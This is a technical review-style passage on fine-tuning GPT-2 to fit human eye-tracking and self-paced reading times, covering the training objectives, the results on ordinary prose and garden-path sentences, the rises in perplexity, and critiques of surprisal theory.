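In practice the regression uses more words, but not many more. Kiegeland and colleagues list a batch size of 1, so the coefficients apparently come from a single sentence. Sentences in Dundee and Provo average about 20 words. The algorithm updates the weights after every two sentences and processes 5,000 sentences in all, which is about five passes through the Dundee training set of 980 sentences or almost 90 through the 56 sentences from Provo.

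Surprisal explains so little of the variation in reading times that a regression fitted to 20 words will often give it a negative slope by chance. If the regression's errors are normal and independent, GPT-2's initial reading-time fit implies a negative slope in roughly a fifth to a third of sentences. In those sentences the gradient reverses, and training makes the words that people read slowly more probable. Over thousands of sentences the positive slopes should outweigh the negative ones, but the training signal is noisy.

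Yoshida and colleagues changed the method in several ways for garden-path sentences. They used self-paced reading, so their regression allows for spillover by including the surprisals of the current word and the two before it. A word's gradient therefore depends on its own residual and those of the next two words. Kiegeland and colleagues used only the current word, reasoning that eye tracking suffers less from spillover, but they acknowledge that leaving out the preceding words is a limitation.

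Yoshida and colleagues also calculated the coefficients only from words outside the critical region of each garden-path sentence, then measured the error on the critical words too. Those coefficients do not minimise the measured error, so a small change in them can reduce it to first order. This allowed their models to improve the estimates by steepening the slope. In the original method, the coefficients minimise the same error that determines the reward, so a small change in the slope gives no first-order improvement.

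Their penalty against this, which training minimises along with the error, is

*λ* × ‖*β* − *β*₀‖²

where *β*₀ contains the coefficients that the original GPT-2 gives on the whole training set. This should also make reversed slopes less common. The term limits changes in the regression only. Their objective has no KL penalty to limit changes in GPT-2's predictions.

### The KL penalty and the full objective

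Kiegeland and colleagues do include a KL penalty. For each context *c*, it compares the predictions of the original GPT-2, *p*ref, with those of the model in training, *p*θ:

KL = sum over possible next words *u* of *p*ref(*u* | *c*) × log [ *p*ref(*u* | *c*) / *p*θ(*u* | *c*) ]

The penalty averages this over contexts. It starts at zero. The full objective, which training maximises, is

*J*(θ) = −min over *β* of E[ (*ψ* − **x**θ · *β*)² ] − *λ* × E[ KL(*p*ref ‖ *p*θ) ]

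The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the weights of the model in training.
- *ψ* is the measured gaze duration of a word in its context.
- **x**θ contains the word's predictors, of which only surprisal depends on θ.
- *β* contains the regression coefficients. Training computes them afresh for each batch and does not keep them.
- E is an average over words and contexts.
- *λ* is zero or a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty.

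Kiegeland and colleagues tried weights of *λ* = 0, 5, 50 and 500. Preference training normally uses much smaller weights, but here the reward is measured in squared milliseconds and is often in the thousands.

In the four-word example, suppose that the probability of word 3 rises from 1/64 to 1/32 and all the alternatives shrink in proportion. The KL divergence at that position is about 0.005 nats, or 0.0012 averaged over the four words. With *λ* = 500, the penalty is only 0.6, while the reward rises by 127. Doubling the probability of a more likely word, from 1/4 to 1/2, gives a divergence of 0.13 nats, over 25 times as much. Correcting one improbable word therefore adds very little to the penalty, provided that GPT-2 can do it without changing its other predictions. A change in the weights usually does change them, and the penalty includes those changes in every context it covers.

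### Comparison with preference training

The idea of fitting the regression implicitly comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

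Developers usually train a separate network to estimate the scores, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation instead derives each score from the language model itself, as a constant times log [ *p*θ(answer) / *p*ref(answer) ], plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels out. Training the language model to predict people's choices therefore also fits the model of human preferences.

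The reading-time method works like direct preference optimisation but uses a different model of human behaviour. It replaces the Bradley–Terry model of choices between pairs with a regression of single reading times on surprisal. The gradients are still similar. Direct preference optimisation raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, so the weights cancel out, much as those in the reading-time gradient do over a sentence.

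Direct preference optimisation derives its formula for the scores by solving the whole objective, including the KL penalty. Kiegeland and colleagues instead left the penalty out when they solved for the regression coefficients and added it separately. They suggest that future work could follow the original derivation more closely.

The reading-time method also reverses the direction of the penalty, measuring KL(*p*ref ‖ *p*θ) where preference training usually measures KL(*p*θ ‖ *p*ref). Suppose only two words can come next and the original GPT-2 gives each a probability of one half. If training cuts one of them to 1 percent, the divergence is 2.33 bits in the reading-time version and 0.92 bits in the usual one. If the original GPT-2 instead gives a word 1 percent and training raises it to one half, the two values swap. The reading-time version therefore penalizes training more for making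 GPT-2's likely words improbable, and less for making its unlikely words probable.

### No term for predicting the text

Nothing in the objective rewards the model for predicting the words of the text. The KL penalty comes closest, since the original GPT-2 does not change and minimising the penalty is therefore equivalent to training the model to predict words sampled from GPT-2. The penalty can keep the model close to GPT-2, but it penalises any departure, including one that would improve text prediction.

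Preference training does not have to leave such a term out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human rankings of answers. Its objective has a reward and a KL penalty, plus a third term:

*γ* × average log probability of text from the original training data

The researchers added this term because preference training had lowered scores on public language benchmarks. The same term would be easy to add when training on reading times, since GPT-2 already computes the log probability of every word in the reading data.

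The data also don't match the theory. The objective of Kiegeland and colleagues averages over text sampled from the original GPT-2, but they had no reading times for such text and used human-written newspaper articles, stories, film reviews and encyclopedia entries instead. They leave the effect of this substitution for future work. Collecting the missing data would require tracking people's eyes as they read GPT-2's output. Preference data can meet a similar requirement because developers can ask people to judge a model's own answers, and most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from earlier versions of the model.

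*EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and Cretton, 2024) provides some suitable data, the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading texts from three large language models. The models generated the texts using five procedures for choosing the next word from a model's probabilities. The texts would match the theory exactly only if training started from the model that wrote them and the procedure sampled words in proportion to their probabilities.

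## What did the trained models gain, and what did they lose?

Training GPT-2 on reading times improved its fit to reading times on new sentences but made it worse at predicting text. Kiegeland and colleagues found this when training on ordinary prose, and Yoshida and colleagues when training on garden-path sentences. In both experiments, perplexity rose and scores on a grammar test fell slightly. Most of the improvement in fit is real, though small in absolute terms. Neither experiment shows how much of the loss is due to the human data and how much any fine-tuning of this kind would cause.

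### Gains on ordinary prose

Kiegeland and colleagues used the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 (117, 345 and 762 million parameters). They trained each model separately on three eye-tracking collections, Dundee, Provo and ZuCo, and tested each trained version on all three, which makes nine pairs of training and test data. Ten people read the newspaper articles in Dundee, and two groups of 12 and 18 people read the Wikipedia sentences and film reviews in ZuCo. The researchers set aside 40 percent of each collection for testing and drew a training set from the rest three times, with different random seeds. The training sets averaged about 20,900 words for Dundee, 7,800 for ZuCo and 1,100 for Provo.

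The table shows the fit to gaze durations before training and at its peak during training, in hundredths of a nat per word, averaged over the seeds. These runs had no KL penalty.

| Trained on | Tested on | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Dundee | 0.78 → 1.11 | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.98 |
| Dundee | Provo | 2.14 → 2.52 | 2.04 → 2.14 | 1.67 → 2.19 |
| Dundee | ZuCo | 1.41 → 1.75 | 1.37 → 1.53 | 1.17 → 1.59 |
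| Provo | Dundee | 0.78 → 1.01 | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.78 |
| Provo | Provo | 2.14 → 2.67 | 2.04 → 2.36 | 1.67 → 2.43 |
| Provo | ZuCo | 1.41 → 1.69 | 1.37 → 1.45 | 1.17 → 1.34 |
| ZuCo | Dundee | 0.78 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.69 |
| ZuCo | Provo | 2.14 → 2.18 | 2.04 → 2.18 | 1.67 → 1.71 |
| ZuCo | ZuCo | 1.41 → 2.26 | 1.37 → 1.94 | 1.17 → 2.12 |

The largest gain was 81 percent, for GPT-2 large trained and tested on ZuCo. Even there, if the regression's errors are normally distributed, surprisal explained only about 4.2 percent of the variance that word length and frequency left unexplained, up from about 2.3 percent.

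The average gain was 45 percent when the training and test sentences came from the same collection, and 16 percent when they came from different collections. The 16 percent gain is better evidence that the models learned something general about readers. Sentences from one collection share the same readers and much the same style. A model trained on Dundee can therefore improve on other Dundee sentences by learning how ten particular people read one newspaper, but that could not explain an improvement on ZuCo.

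Training on ZuCo barely helped on Provo, with gains of 2 to 6 percent. The Provo test set has only 54 sentences, so small changes there mean little. GPT-2 large, for example, improved from 1.67 to 1.71. That adds up to less than half a nat over about 1,100 words, and a few words could account for it. Prediction error on Provo did not fall consistently for models trained on Dundee or ZuCo.

GPT-2 small had the best fit before training, as inverse scaling would suggest, and it still had the highest fit after training in all nine pairs, though it tied with the medium model in one. GPT-2 large started with the lowest fit but overtook the medium model in five pairs.

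The regression coefficient for surprisal also tended to rise during training, while the one for word length tended to fall, so the trained surprisals may have absorbed some of the information that length had supplied. That overlap would not improve the fit by itself, because the baseline regression already includes length.

Kiegeland and colleagues also trained on two other measures. Total reading times gave broadly similar results, with a best gain of 87 percent. First fixation durations gave some very large percentage gains, but most of these mean little. GPT-2 large improved by 1,397 percent on Dundee, but its starting fit was only 0.08 hundredths of a nat. The same model, trained on Dundee, went from 1.29 to 5.07 on Provo, with a standard error of 1.77 across seeds. First fixations depend little on context, so a jump of that size looks more like unstable training than better prediction.

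### The choice of checkpoint and the random control

The gains in the table are somewhat too high, because Kiegeland and colleagues measured the fit on the test data every 50 steps, about 100 times in each run, and reported the highest value. A fluctuating score will sometimes exceed its starting value by luck, and the highest value can't be lower than the starting value. That all 27 results in the table are positive is therefore only weak evidence of improvement. The usual remedy is to choose the stopping point on separate data and use the test set once.

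A control experiment gives an idea of the size of this bias. The researchers trained the models again on random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the real gaze durations. In most cases the fit to real reading times got worse as training went on, but the highest value was still up to 9 percent above the starting value.

Averaged over all 27 combinations of model and data, the gain was 2.4 percent with random times and 26 percent with real ones. Picking the best moment accounts for roughly a tenth of the average gain, but for much more of the smallest gains. When GPT-2 small was trained on Provo and tested on ZuCo, the gain was 9 percent with random times and 20 percent with real ones. When GPT-2 large was trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo, the gain was 2.4 percent with random times and 2.1 percent with real ones, so the human data added no detectable gain.

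### Perplexity, language tests and repetitive text

Kiegeland and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on the test texts before training with its perplexity at the point of best fit, which usually came near the end of training. Perplexity generally went up. They show this in graphs but don't give exact figures.

The results of the language tests also appear only in graphs. The trained models were generally slightly less accurate on the grammar test BLiMP. They also tended to do slightly worse on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. People can easily guess that word after reading the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone, so the test measures the use of wider context. No improvement appeared, although earlier reports that training on eye movements or brain recordings helps with language tasks had given some reason to expect one.

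In section 5.3, Kiegeland and colleagues mistakenly write that above a certain size, a model's fit to reading times increases as its perplexity decreases. Earlier studies found that the fit decreases, as the paper's introduction correctly states. The fine-tuning result agrees with those studies, since fit and perplexity rise together in both. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) has since tested whether the decline in fit arises because large models had already seen the test texts during training, and concludes that it does not.

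In another test, the models continued 500 three-word openings from news articles, writing up to 50 tokens for each. The table shows the average percentage of distinct words in a continuation, for models trained and tested on the same collection. A lower number means more repetition.

| Trained on | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading times | 82.5 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Dundee | 81.1 | 80.8 | 67.1 |
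| Provo | 72.2 | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| ZuCo | 79.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 |

Training on Provo hurt the models most, perhaps because they went through its few training sentences so many times. The low figure for GPT-2 large on Dundee varied widely between seeds (±14.7), so probably only some runs went badly wrong. The amount of repetition also depended on when training stopped. GPT-2 large trained on Provo scored 68.9 percent at the checkpoint that did best on Provo, but 82.9 percent at the one that did best on ZuCo.

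The trained models also spread information less evenly over their text. In all nine cases in the table, the surprisal of the generated words, measured with a separate language model, varied more after training. Some linguists hold that people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence, so one might have expected training on reading times to reduce this variation.

### Garden-path sentences

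Yoshida and colleagues applied the method to sentences that ordinary language models handle badly. Their data came from a large self-paced reading experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 220 to 440 readers per sentence and three kinds of garden path:

- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" means that the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm.
- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" leaves out "that" after "found".
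- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" leaves out the comma after "attacked".

In each case, readers discover the mistake at "remained". Every sentence has a matched version without the ambiguity, and the garden-path effect is the difference in reading time between the two.

Yoshida and colleagues started with 24 pairs of each kind and dropped one item with data errors. They ran the training 23 times, each time holding out one pair of each kind for testing. The training sentences shared neither the misleading verbs nor the critical words with the held-out ones, so a model could not succeed by memorising them. The training sets averaged 1,645 words.

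To turn surprisals into milliseconds, the researchers fitted a regression to 39 ordinary sentences from the same experiment and applied it to the garden-path sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), which uses the same procedure, explains that if surprisal fully accounts for reading difficulty, its relationship to reading time in easy sentences should also hold in hard ones.

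The table shows the percentage of the human delay that GPT-2 small reproduced on held-out sentences. The delay is measured at the word after "remained", the position earlier studies had focused on.

| Construction | Before training | Trained on all three | Trained on this one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fed" | 7 | 73 | 67 |
| "found" | 19 | 83 | 73 |
| "attacked" | 15 | 73 | 54 |

The trained models also ranked the three constructions in the same order of difficulty as people did. The original models had ranked "attacked" as harder than "fed", although people find "fed" the hardest.

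Training on one construction also increased the predicted delays for the others. After training on "fed" sentences alone, GPT-2 small's estimate rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for "found" and from 18.1 to 48.9 for "attacked". Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the models learned something general about garden paths. The percentages in the table imply human delays of about 50 milliseconds for "found" and 120 for "attacked", but the model predicted nearly the same delay for both. It may have learned only to assign higher surprisal to unexpected verbs, without learning how much harder one construction is than another.

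The most surprising gain was on ordinary prose. Yoshida and colleagues tested how well the models fit self-paced reading times on stories from Natural Stories, passages from the Brown corpus of American English and parts of three unpublished novels (the UCL corpus). The fit improved for every model size on all three corpora, although the models had trained on fewer than 2,000 words of mostly peculiar sentences. The training therefore did more than adapt the models to garden-path sentences.

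### The cost in general prediction

Yoshida and colleagues report exact perplexities. The last column of the table gives each increase in nats per token, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new perplexity to the old.

| Model | Text | Before | After | Rise (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Natural Stories | 53.0 | 80.1 | 0.41 |
| Small | Brown | 78.4 | 130.2 | 0.51 |
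| Small | UCL | 61.0 | 100.3 | 0.50 |
| Medium | Natural Stories | 43.8 | 58.8 | 0.29 |
| Medium | Brown | 64.9 | 93.1 | 0.36 |
| Medium | UCL | 50.6 | 73.5 | 0.37 |
| Large | Natural Stories | 39.2 | 76.7 | 0.67 |
| Large | Brown | 59.5 | 121.0 | 0.71 |
| Large | UCL | 48.4 | 81.9 | 0.52 |

A rise of 0.41 nats means the model gives the actual next word about two thirds of the probability it did before, as a geometric average. For GPT-2 large on Natural Stories, the fraction is about half.

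A few bad runs probably inflate the numbers for GPT-2 large. Its perplexity on Natural Stories has a standard error of 14.3 over the 23 runs, compared with 0.9 for the small model. If one run caused all of that spread, the other 22 would have a perplexity of about 62, a rise of 0.47 nats, which is still larger than the rise in the other two models.

Accuracy on BLiMP fell from 82.1 to 80.3 percent for the small model, from 82.7 to 82.2 for the medium one and from 83.6 to 80.7 for the large one.

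Yoshida and colleagues conclude that general abilities are "largely preserved". They point out that the losses are similar in size to those reported by Kiegeland and colleagues, that BLiMP accuracy is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and that perplexity is far below 50,257, the value for a model that assigns equal probability to every word piece in GPT-2's vocabulary.

That last comparison is too lenient, because its scale would make almost any loss look minor. GPT-2 small keeps 94 percent of its original advantage over such a model on Natural Stories, measured in nats. But on the same scale, replacing GPT-2 small with GPT-2 large, which has more than six times as many parameters, increases the advantage by only 4 percent.

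The loss in text prediction is easier to judge against the differences between the original models. On Natural Stories, GPT-2 large is 0.30 nats per token better than GPT-2 small. Garden-path training made the small model 0.41 nats per token worse, which is more than that gap. After training, the medium model has a higher perplexity than the original small model on all three texts. "Largely preserved" fairly describes the BLiMP scores, at least for the small and medium models, but text prediction got substantially worse.

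### The relative-clause test

Yoshida and colleagues worried that their method might be able to reproduce any reading times, in which case its success on garden paths would be little evidence about the role of prediction. So they tested it on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". The verb is, if anything, easier to predict in the first phrase, because more words come before it. The usual explanation is that readers have to recall "the reporter" from further back to connect it with "attacked".

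The training mostly failed. Before training, the models on average predicted a small speed-up at the verb where people slow down. Afterwards they predicted a slowdown, but even the best model, GPT-2 large, reproduced only 22 percent of the human effect. The fit to ordinary reading times got worse in most cases, whereas garden-path training had improved it in every case.

The test is not entirely clear-cut, because the regression also differed. For garden paths, Yoshida and colleagues included the surprisals of the preceding words to allow for spillover. They deliberately left these out for relative clauses, because a slow reading of "attacked" could otherwise count as spillover from the unexpected "senator". The models may therefore have failed because the difficulty comes from memory or because the regression had fewer predictors.

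The failed training still damaged general prediction. The next table compares it with garden-path training.

| Model | Perplexity rise, garden paths (nats) | Perplexity rise, relative clauses (nats) | BLiMP before | BLiMP after garden paths | BLiMP after relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.41 | 0.28 | 82.1 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| Medium | 0.29 | 0.24 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Large | 0.67 | 0.46 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 77.2 |

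Relative-clause training raised perplexity on Natural Stories by roughly 70 to 80 percent as much as garden-path training did. It also lowered BLiMP accuracy more than garden-path training did, and it produced very little gain.

### How much of the loss comes from the human data?

The relative-clause result suggests that a model can lose much of its ability to predict text without becoming more like a human reader. Some of the loss in the successful runs may therefore come from the fine-tuning itself, since its objective does not reward text prediction.

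Kiegeland and colleagues trained models on random reading times, which could have shown whether the loss came from matching people or from the training procedure. Random times carry no information about readers, so any rise in perplexity after training on them must come from the procedure. If perplexity rose about as much as with real times, the loss would have little to do with human reading, but if it hardly rose, the loss would come from matching people. The researchers report how well this control fit reading times but not its perplexity, and Yoshida and colleagues did not run a random control.

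Relative-clause training is only a rough substitute, because its reading times came from people and the models learned a little from them. The erratic behaviour of GPT-2 large also suggests that the training procedure caused some of the damage. It produced the most variable text in one experiment and the most variable perplexity in the other, and two of its 24 relative-clause runs failed so badly that Yoshida and colleagues excluded them. More careful training on the same data might avoid some of this damage.

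### Does a better fit mean a better model of the reader?

In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) argues that we can learn little about human prediction from success in this kind of training. The criticism covers both experiments, including the one on ordinary prose, which Cotterell co-authored.

The argument rests on a short construction. Take any context, and let *d*(*w*) be the difficulty of each word *w* that could come next. Now define a language model by

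*q*(*w*) = e^(−*d*(*w*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of e^(−*d*) over all possible next words, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprisal of *w* in nats is then *d*(*w*) + log *Z*. Suppose that only two words are possible, with difficulties of 1 and 3. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and their surprisals 0.13 and 2.13, so the surprisals differ by exactly as much as the difficulties. The same works for any pattern of difficulty, on the mild condition that the difficulty of ending a sentence stays within some limit. (Without it, the model might generate sentences that never end.)

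Whatever the reading times, some language model can thus reproduce them, so finding one is no evidence for surprisal theory. Cotterell argues that the theory makes testable predictions only if researchers choose the model on independent grounds, such as what they know about human memory. For two decades researchers had such grounds, because they assumed that the best model of a large body of text was also the best model of the reader. Inverse scaling undermined that assumption. Yoshida and colleagues raise the same worry themselves, and ask what evidence could falsify surprisal theory if training can produce whatever probabilities are needed.

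The construction proves that a suitable model exists, but training GPT-2 on 1,645 words may not find one that works for new verbs, other sentence structures and ordinary stories. The relative-clause test shows that training can fail. Cotterell regards that failure as a practical limit, which better training might remove. Cotterell also proposes, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, to judge a theory by whether its adjustments lead to successful new predictions or only accommodate failures after the fact, and puts the garden-path training in the second group. The improved fit to ordinary prose is evidence against that judgment, because those reading times were not used in the training.

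Separately, surprise may not be the only cause of the delay in garden-path sentences. Timkey et al. (2026) tracked 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared their eye movements with 409 kinds of surprisal estimates. Surprisal approximated the early effects of resolving an ambiguity well, but it did not explain why readers also went back to reread more. Timkey et al. attribute the extra rereading to detecting or correcting mistakes.

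In self-paced reading, people usually cannot look back, so any time they spend correcting a mistake is added to the current word or the next few. A model trained on those times can only fit that extra time through surprisal. The share of the delay that GPT-2 small accounts for in "fed" sentences rose about tenfold. If the slope of the regression stays the same, the surprisal gap between the ambiguous and unambiguous versions must also grow roughly tenfold. A gap of 1 bit would become 10 bits, so "remained" would go from half as probable in the ambiguous version as in the unambiguous one to about a thousandth as probable. If readers spend part of the delay correcting a mistake, such a model overstates how unlikely they considered the word.

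### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated either experiment on a model larger or newer than GPT-2. In the closest study, *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) to estimate how many milliseconds an average reader would spend on each word of a sentence. They then fine-tuned each model on real reading times and asked again.

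After training on 108 sentences, the models' estimates explained 15–21 percent of the variance in self-paced reading times for Natural Stories, up from 2–5 percent. A regression on word length, frequency and GPT-2 surprisal explained 8 percent. The results for eye tracking were mixed. After training on 303 sentences from OneStop, a collection of news articles, GPT-4o-mini did best, explaining 57 percent of the variance, but Gemma and Qwen did worse than without training. Clark and colleagues left out a Llama model because it often returned computer code or other unusable output.

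This is a different task, because a model can learn to write "230" next to a word without changing the probability it assigns to that word in ordinary text. Clark and colleagues neither trained the models' surprisals nor reported perplexity or any test of general ability, so their results don't indicate whether larger models would suffer the same loss.

An undated talk abstract, *Leveraging Eye-Tracking Data to Align Language Models with Human Repeated Reading Behavior*, proposes a study closer to a replication but reports no results. In OneStop, participants read a fifth of the material twice. The plan is to fine-tune several models so that their word probabilities change between the two readings in line with people's reading times, partly by adjusting the induction heads that copy earlier text. Those heads also help models learn from examples in their input, so the plan includes testing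 whether the models keep that ability.

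## Why would matching reading times make text prediction worse?

A language model predicts text best when its probabilities match those of the text, so moving them towards anything else makes its predictions worse. Readers' expectations differ from the statistics of what people write. Reading times also depend on much besides expectation, and a model can reproduce those other influences only by distorting its probabilities. Fine-tuning on a few thousand words can also damage abilities unrelated to reading. The first point follows from arithmetic, but how much each of the other causes contributes in the reading experiments is mostly inference.

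### The cost of leaving the text's probabilities

Suppose that only three words can come next in some context, with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Call the true probabilities *p* and a model's probabilities *q*. The model's average surprisal is

−Σ *p* log *q* = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log (*p*/*q*)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the average surprisal of a perfect predictor. It depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second is the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Any change to a perfect predictor's probabilities therefore raises its average surprisal.

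Suppose readers expect the same three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how much worse a perfect predictor becomes as its probabilities move towards the readers'.

| Distance moved | Model's probabilities | KL divergence (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 2.23 |
| A tenth of the way | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.001 | 2.23 |
| Half way | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.023 | 2.28 |
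| All the way | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.085 | 2.43 |

Going half way costs about a quarter as much as going all the way, and going a tenth of the way costs about 1 percent as much. Average surprisal is at its minimum when *q* equals *p*, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Close to that point, the loss grows with the square of the distance:

KL ≈ ½ Σ (*q* − *p*)² / *p*

A model near the optimum could therefore shift slightly toward the readers' expectations with almost no increase in prediction loss. The increases of 0.29 to 0.71 nats per token that Yoshida and colleagues measured suggest that their models shifted much further.

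GPT-2 is an imperfect predictor, so moving its probabilities toward readers' expectations can improve its predictions. For example, an overconfident model might give the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, for a perplexity of 2.31. If these move in a straight line toward readers' expectations, they reach the true probabilities a third of the way there, where perplexity is 2.23. Perplexity then rises to 2.43 by the time they match readers' expectations. If GPT-2 were overconfident about the same words that surprise readers, a small amount of training on reading times could improve both its text prediction and its match to reading times.

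Matching reading times would improve prediction only if it changed the model's probabilities in ways that lower its average surprisal. Ordinary training has already used far more text to do this for GPT-2, so few easy improvements are left. Changes unrelated to prediction tend to make it less accurate, even when the increases and decreases in odds balance out. For example, if two words in a text each have a probability of one half, and training triples the odds of one and cuts the odds of the other to a third, their probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4. Their surprisals become 0.42 and 2 bits, which raises the average from 1 bit to 1.21. Random errors in the reading times would have this effect on many words at once.

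Even if reading times perfectly recorded what readers expect, training a model to match them would probably still make its text prediction worse, since readers are worse than large models at predicting rare names and seem to make less use of context. Nobody can measure this effect without access to readers' own predictions.

### Changes that leave the reading error the same

Reading-time fit does not depend on the absolute size of a model's surprisals. The table shows three ways to change the surprisals in the earlier four-word example without changing the regression's mean squared error.

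| Change | Surprisals (bits) | Slope (ms per bit) | Constant (ms) | Error (ms²) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 13 | 175 | 205 | 32 |
| Doubled | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 6.5 | 175 | 205 | 1,024 |
| 3 bits added | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 13 | 136 | 205 | 256 |
| Order reversed | 8, 6, 4, 2 | −13 | 305 | 205 | 32 |

Doubling the surprisals leaves the error at 205 but raises perplexity from 32 to 1,024. In the last row, the words that people read slowly are the most probable ones, yet the regression fits the reading times equally well because its slope can be negative.

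The full regression also includes word frequency and length, which allows further changes of this kind. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, worked out the consequences for frequency. They compared surprisal with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the context raises a word's probability:

mutual information = unigram surprisal − surprisal

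Substituting this into the regression gives

time = *a* + *b* × unigram surprisal + *c* × surprisal

= *a* + (*b* + *c*) × unigram surprisal − *c* × mutual information

The two lines predict exactly the same times, although they suggest different theories of reading. In the soup example from Hopton and colleagues, "coriander" has a higher surprisal than "salt", so surprisal theory predicts that it is harder to read. But with ordinary word counts the two words have almost the same mutual information, so a theory based on association predicts that they are equally hard before any effect of frequency. Once the regression includes frequency, both theories fit the reading times equally well.

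Training to match reading times could therefore add any multiple of a word's unigram surprisal to its surprisal without changing the error. Rare words would become less probable than the text warrants, and the coefficient for frequency would fall to compensate. Training could add any multiple of a word's length in the same way.

A real language model can't make all of these changes, because its probabilities have to sum to one. Doubling every surprisal squares every probability, which turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. These sum to 0.54, so the model has to assign the remaining 0.46 as well. In the reading data only one word follows each context, so the model could assign it to words that did not occur. If it had to double the surprisals of all possible continuations, it would have to rescale the squared probabilities, here to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Rescaling shifts the surprisals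 by an amount that varies with the context, and a single regression constant can't fully compensate for that.

The ridge term that Kiegeland and colleagues use also makes the equality inexact, but in the four-word example it changes the error by only about a millionth of a squared millisecond.

An objective that neither rewards nor penalizes perplexity does not directly push it up. The residuals of an ordinary regression are uncorrelated with every predictor, so the gradient points toward raising surprisal on some words and lowering it on others, without stretching surprisals overall or changing their average. But all predictions share the same weights, so the model never makes exactly those changes, and the reward does not correct side effects that raise perplexity.

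### What reading times contain besides prediction

Training treats the whole of a word's residual as evidence about the word's probability, whatever its real cause.

Most of the variation in reading times has other causes. Opedal and colleagues predicted gaze durations in eleven languages from the surprisal, frequency and length of the current word and the one before it. In the languages other than Korean, their regressions explained 25 to 45 percent of the variance, so more than half of the variation between words was left unexplained, even after averaging over readers.

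#### Frequency and length

Surprisal explained only a small part of what the regressions did explain. Rare words tend to be surprising, and in these data surprisal and unigram surprisal had a correlation of 0.57, so some of the credit could go to either. Opedal and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from each surprisal the part that frequency predicts:

adjusted surprisal = surprisal − [covariance of surprisal and unigram surprisal / variance of unigram surprisal] × unigram surprisal

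They then measured each predictor's contribution by adding the predictors to the regression in every possible order and averaging the variance each one explained. The adjusted surprisal explained much less than ordinary surprisal. In every language except Korean, frequency and length each explained considerably more of the variance than context. They concluded that earlier work may have overstated the role of context in reading times.

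This method gives frequency all the credit that the two predictors share. Opedal and colleagues also tried giving all of that credit to surprisal, and frequency still explained more in most languages. Hopton and colleagues later took word frequencies from the language model itself and again found that frequency can predict reading times better than surprisal.

An effect can be dependable even if it explains only a small share of the variance. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, found that surprisal improved predictions of total fixation time beyond word frequency and length, even when the model had access to only the last three words. The standardised effect was 0.073 with 20 words of context, 0.062 with ten, 0.057 with five and 0.050 with three. Readers do respond to context, but three words were enough to produce over two thirds of the effect found with 20. This fits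 the view that reading times mostly reflect nearby words.

#### Eye movements

Gaze duration also depends on how the eyes move. After Opedal and colleagues removed the overlap with frequency, word length still explained about 7 to 12 percent of the variance. They suggest that readers often look at a long word in more than one place, and that planning and making the extra eye movements takes time. If so, the effect may not grow evenly with each letter. A regression that fits a straight line to length would leave the uneven part in the residuals, and training would attribute it to word probability.

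Readers also skip words, and Wilcox and colleagues suggest that they are likely to skip a word that follows a long one. In the data that Kiegeland and colleagues used, the mean gaze duration was 141 milliseconds for Dundee and 92 for ZuCo. Readers typically look at a word for longer than that, so the averages probably count a skipped word as zero for each reader who skipped it. A word's gaze duration would then partly measure how many readers looked at it.

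#### Spillover and anticipation

The regression that Kiegeland and colleagues used does not account for spillover from the previous word. GPT-2 sees that word, so it could learn to assign higher surprisal to words that follow a rare or difficult one. It can't make every possible next word less probable, so it would have to move probability to words that rarely or never occur there, which raises perplexity. This may have contributed to the rise in perplexity in their experiment, but it can't be the only cause, because perplexity also rose when Yoshida and colleagues accounted for spillover in their garden-path regression.

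Readers may also slow down before they know which word is coming. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) tested this on two eye-tracking and two self-paced reading datasets, using contextual entropy, which is the surprisal a model expects on average for the next word. Entropy helped predict reading times beyond surprisal, and in some cases it was the better predictor. If a reader slows down because many continuations are possible, the delay occurs whichever word comes next. A regression without entropy attributes the delay to the word that actually appeared, and training then makes that word less probable.

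#### Recovering from a wrong analysis

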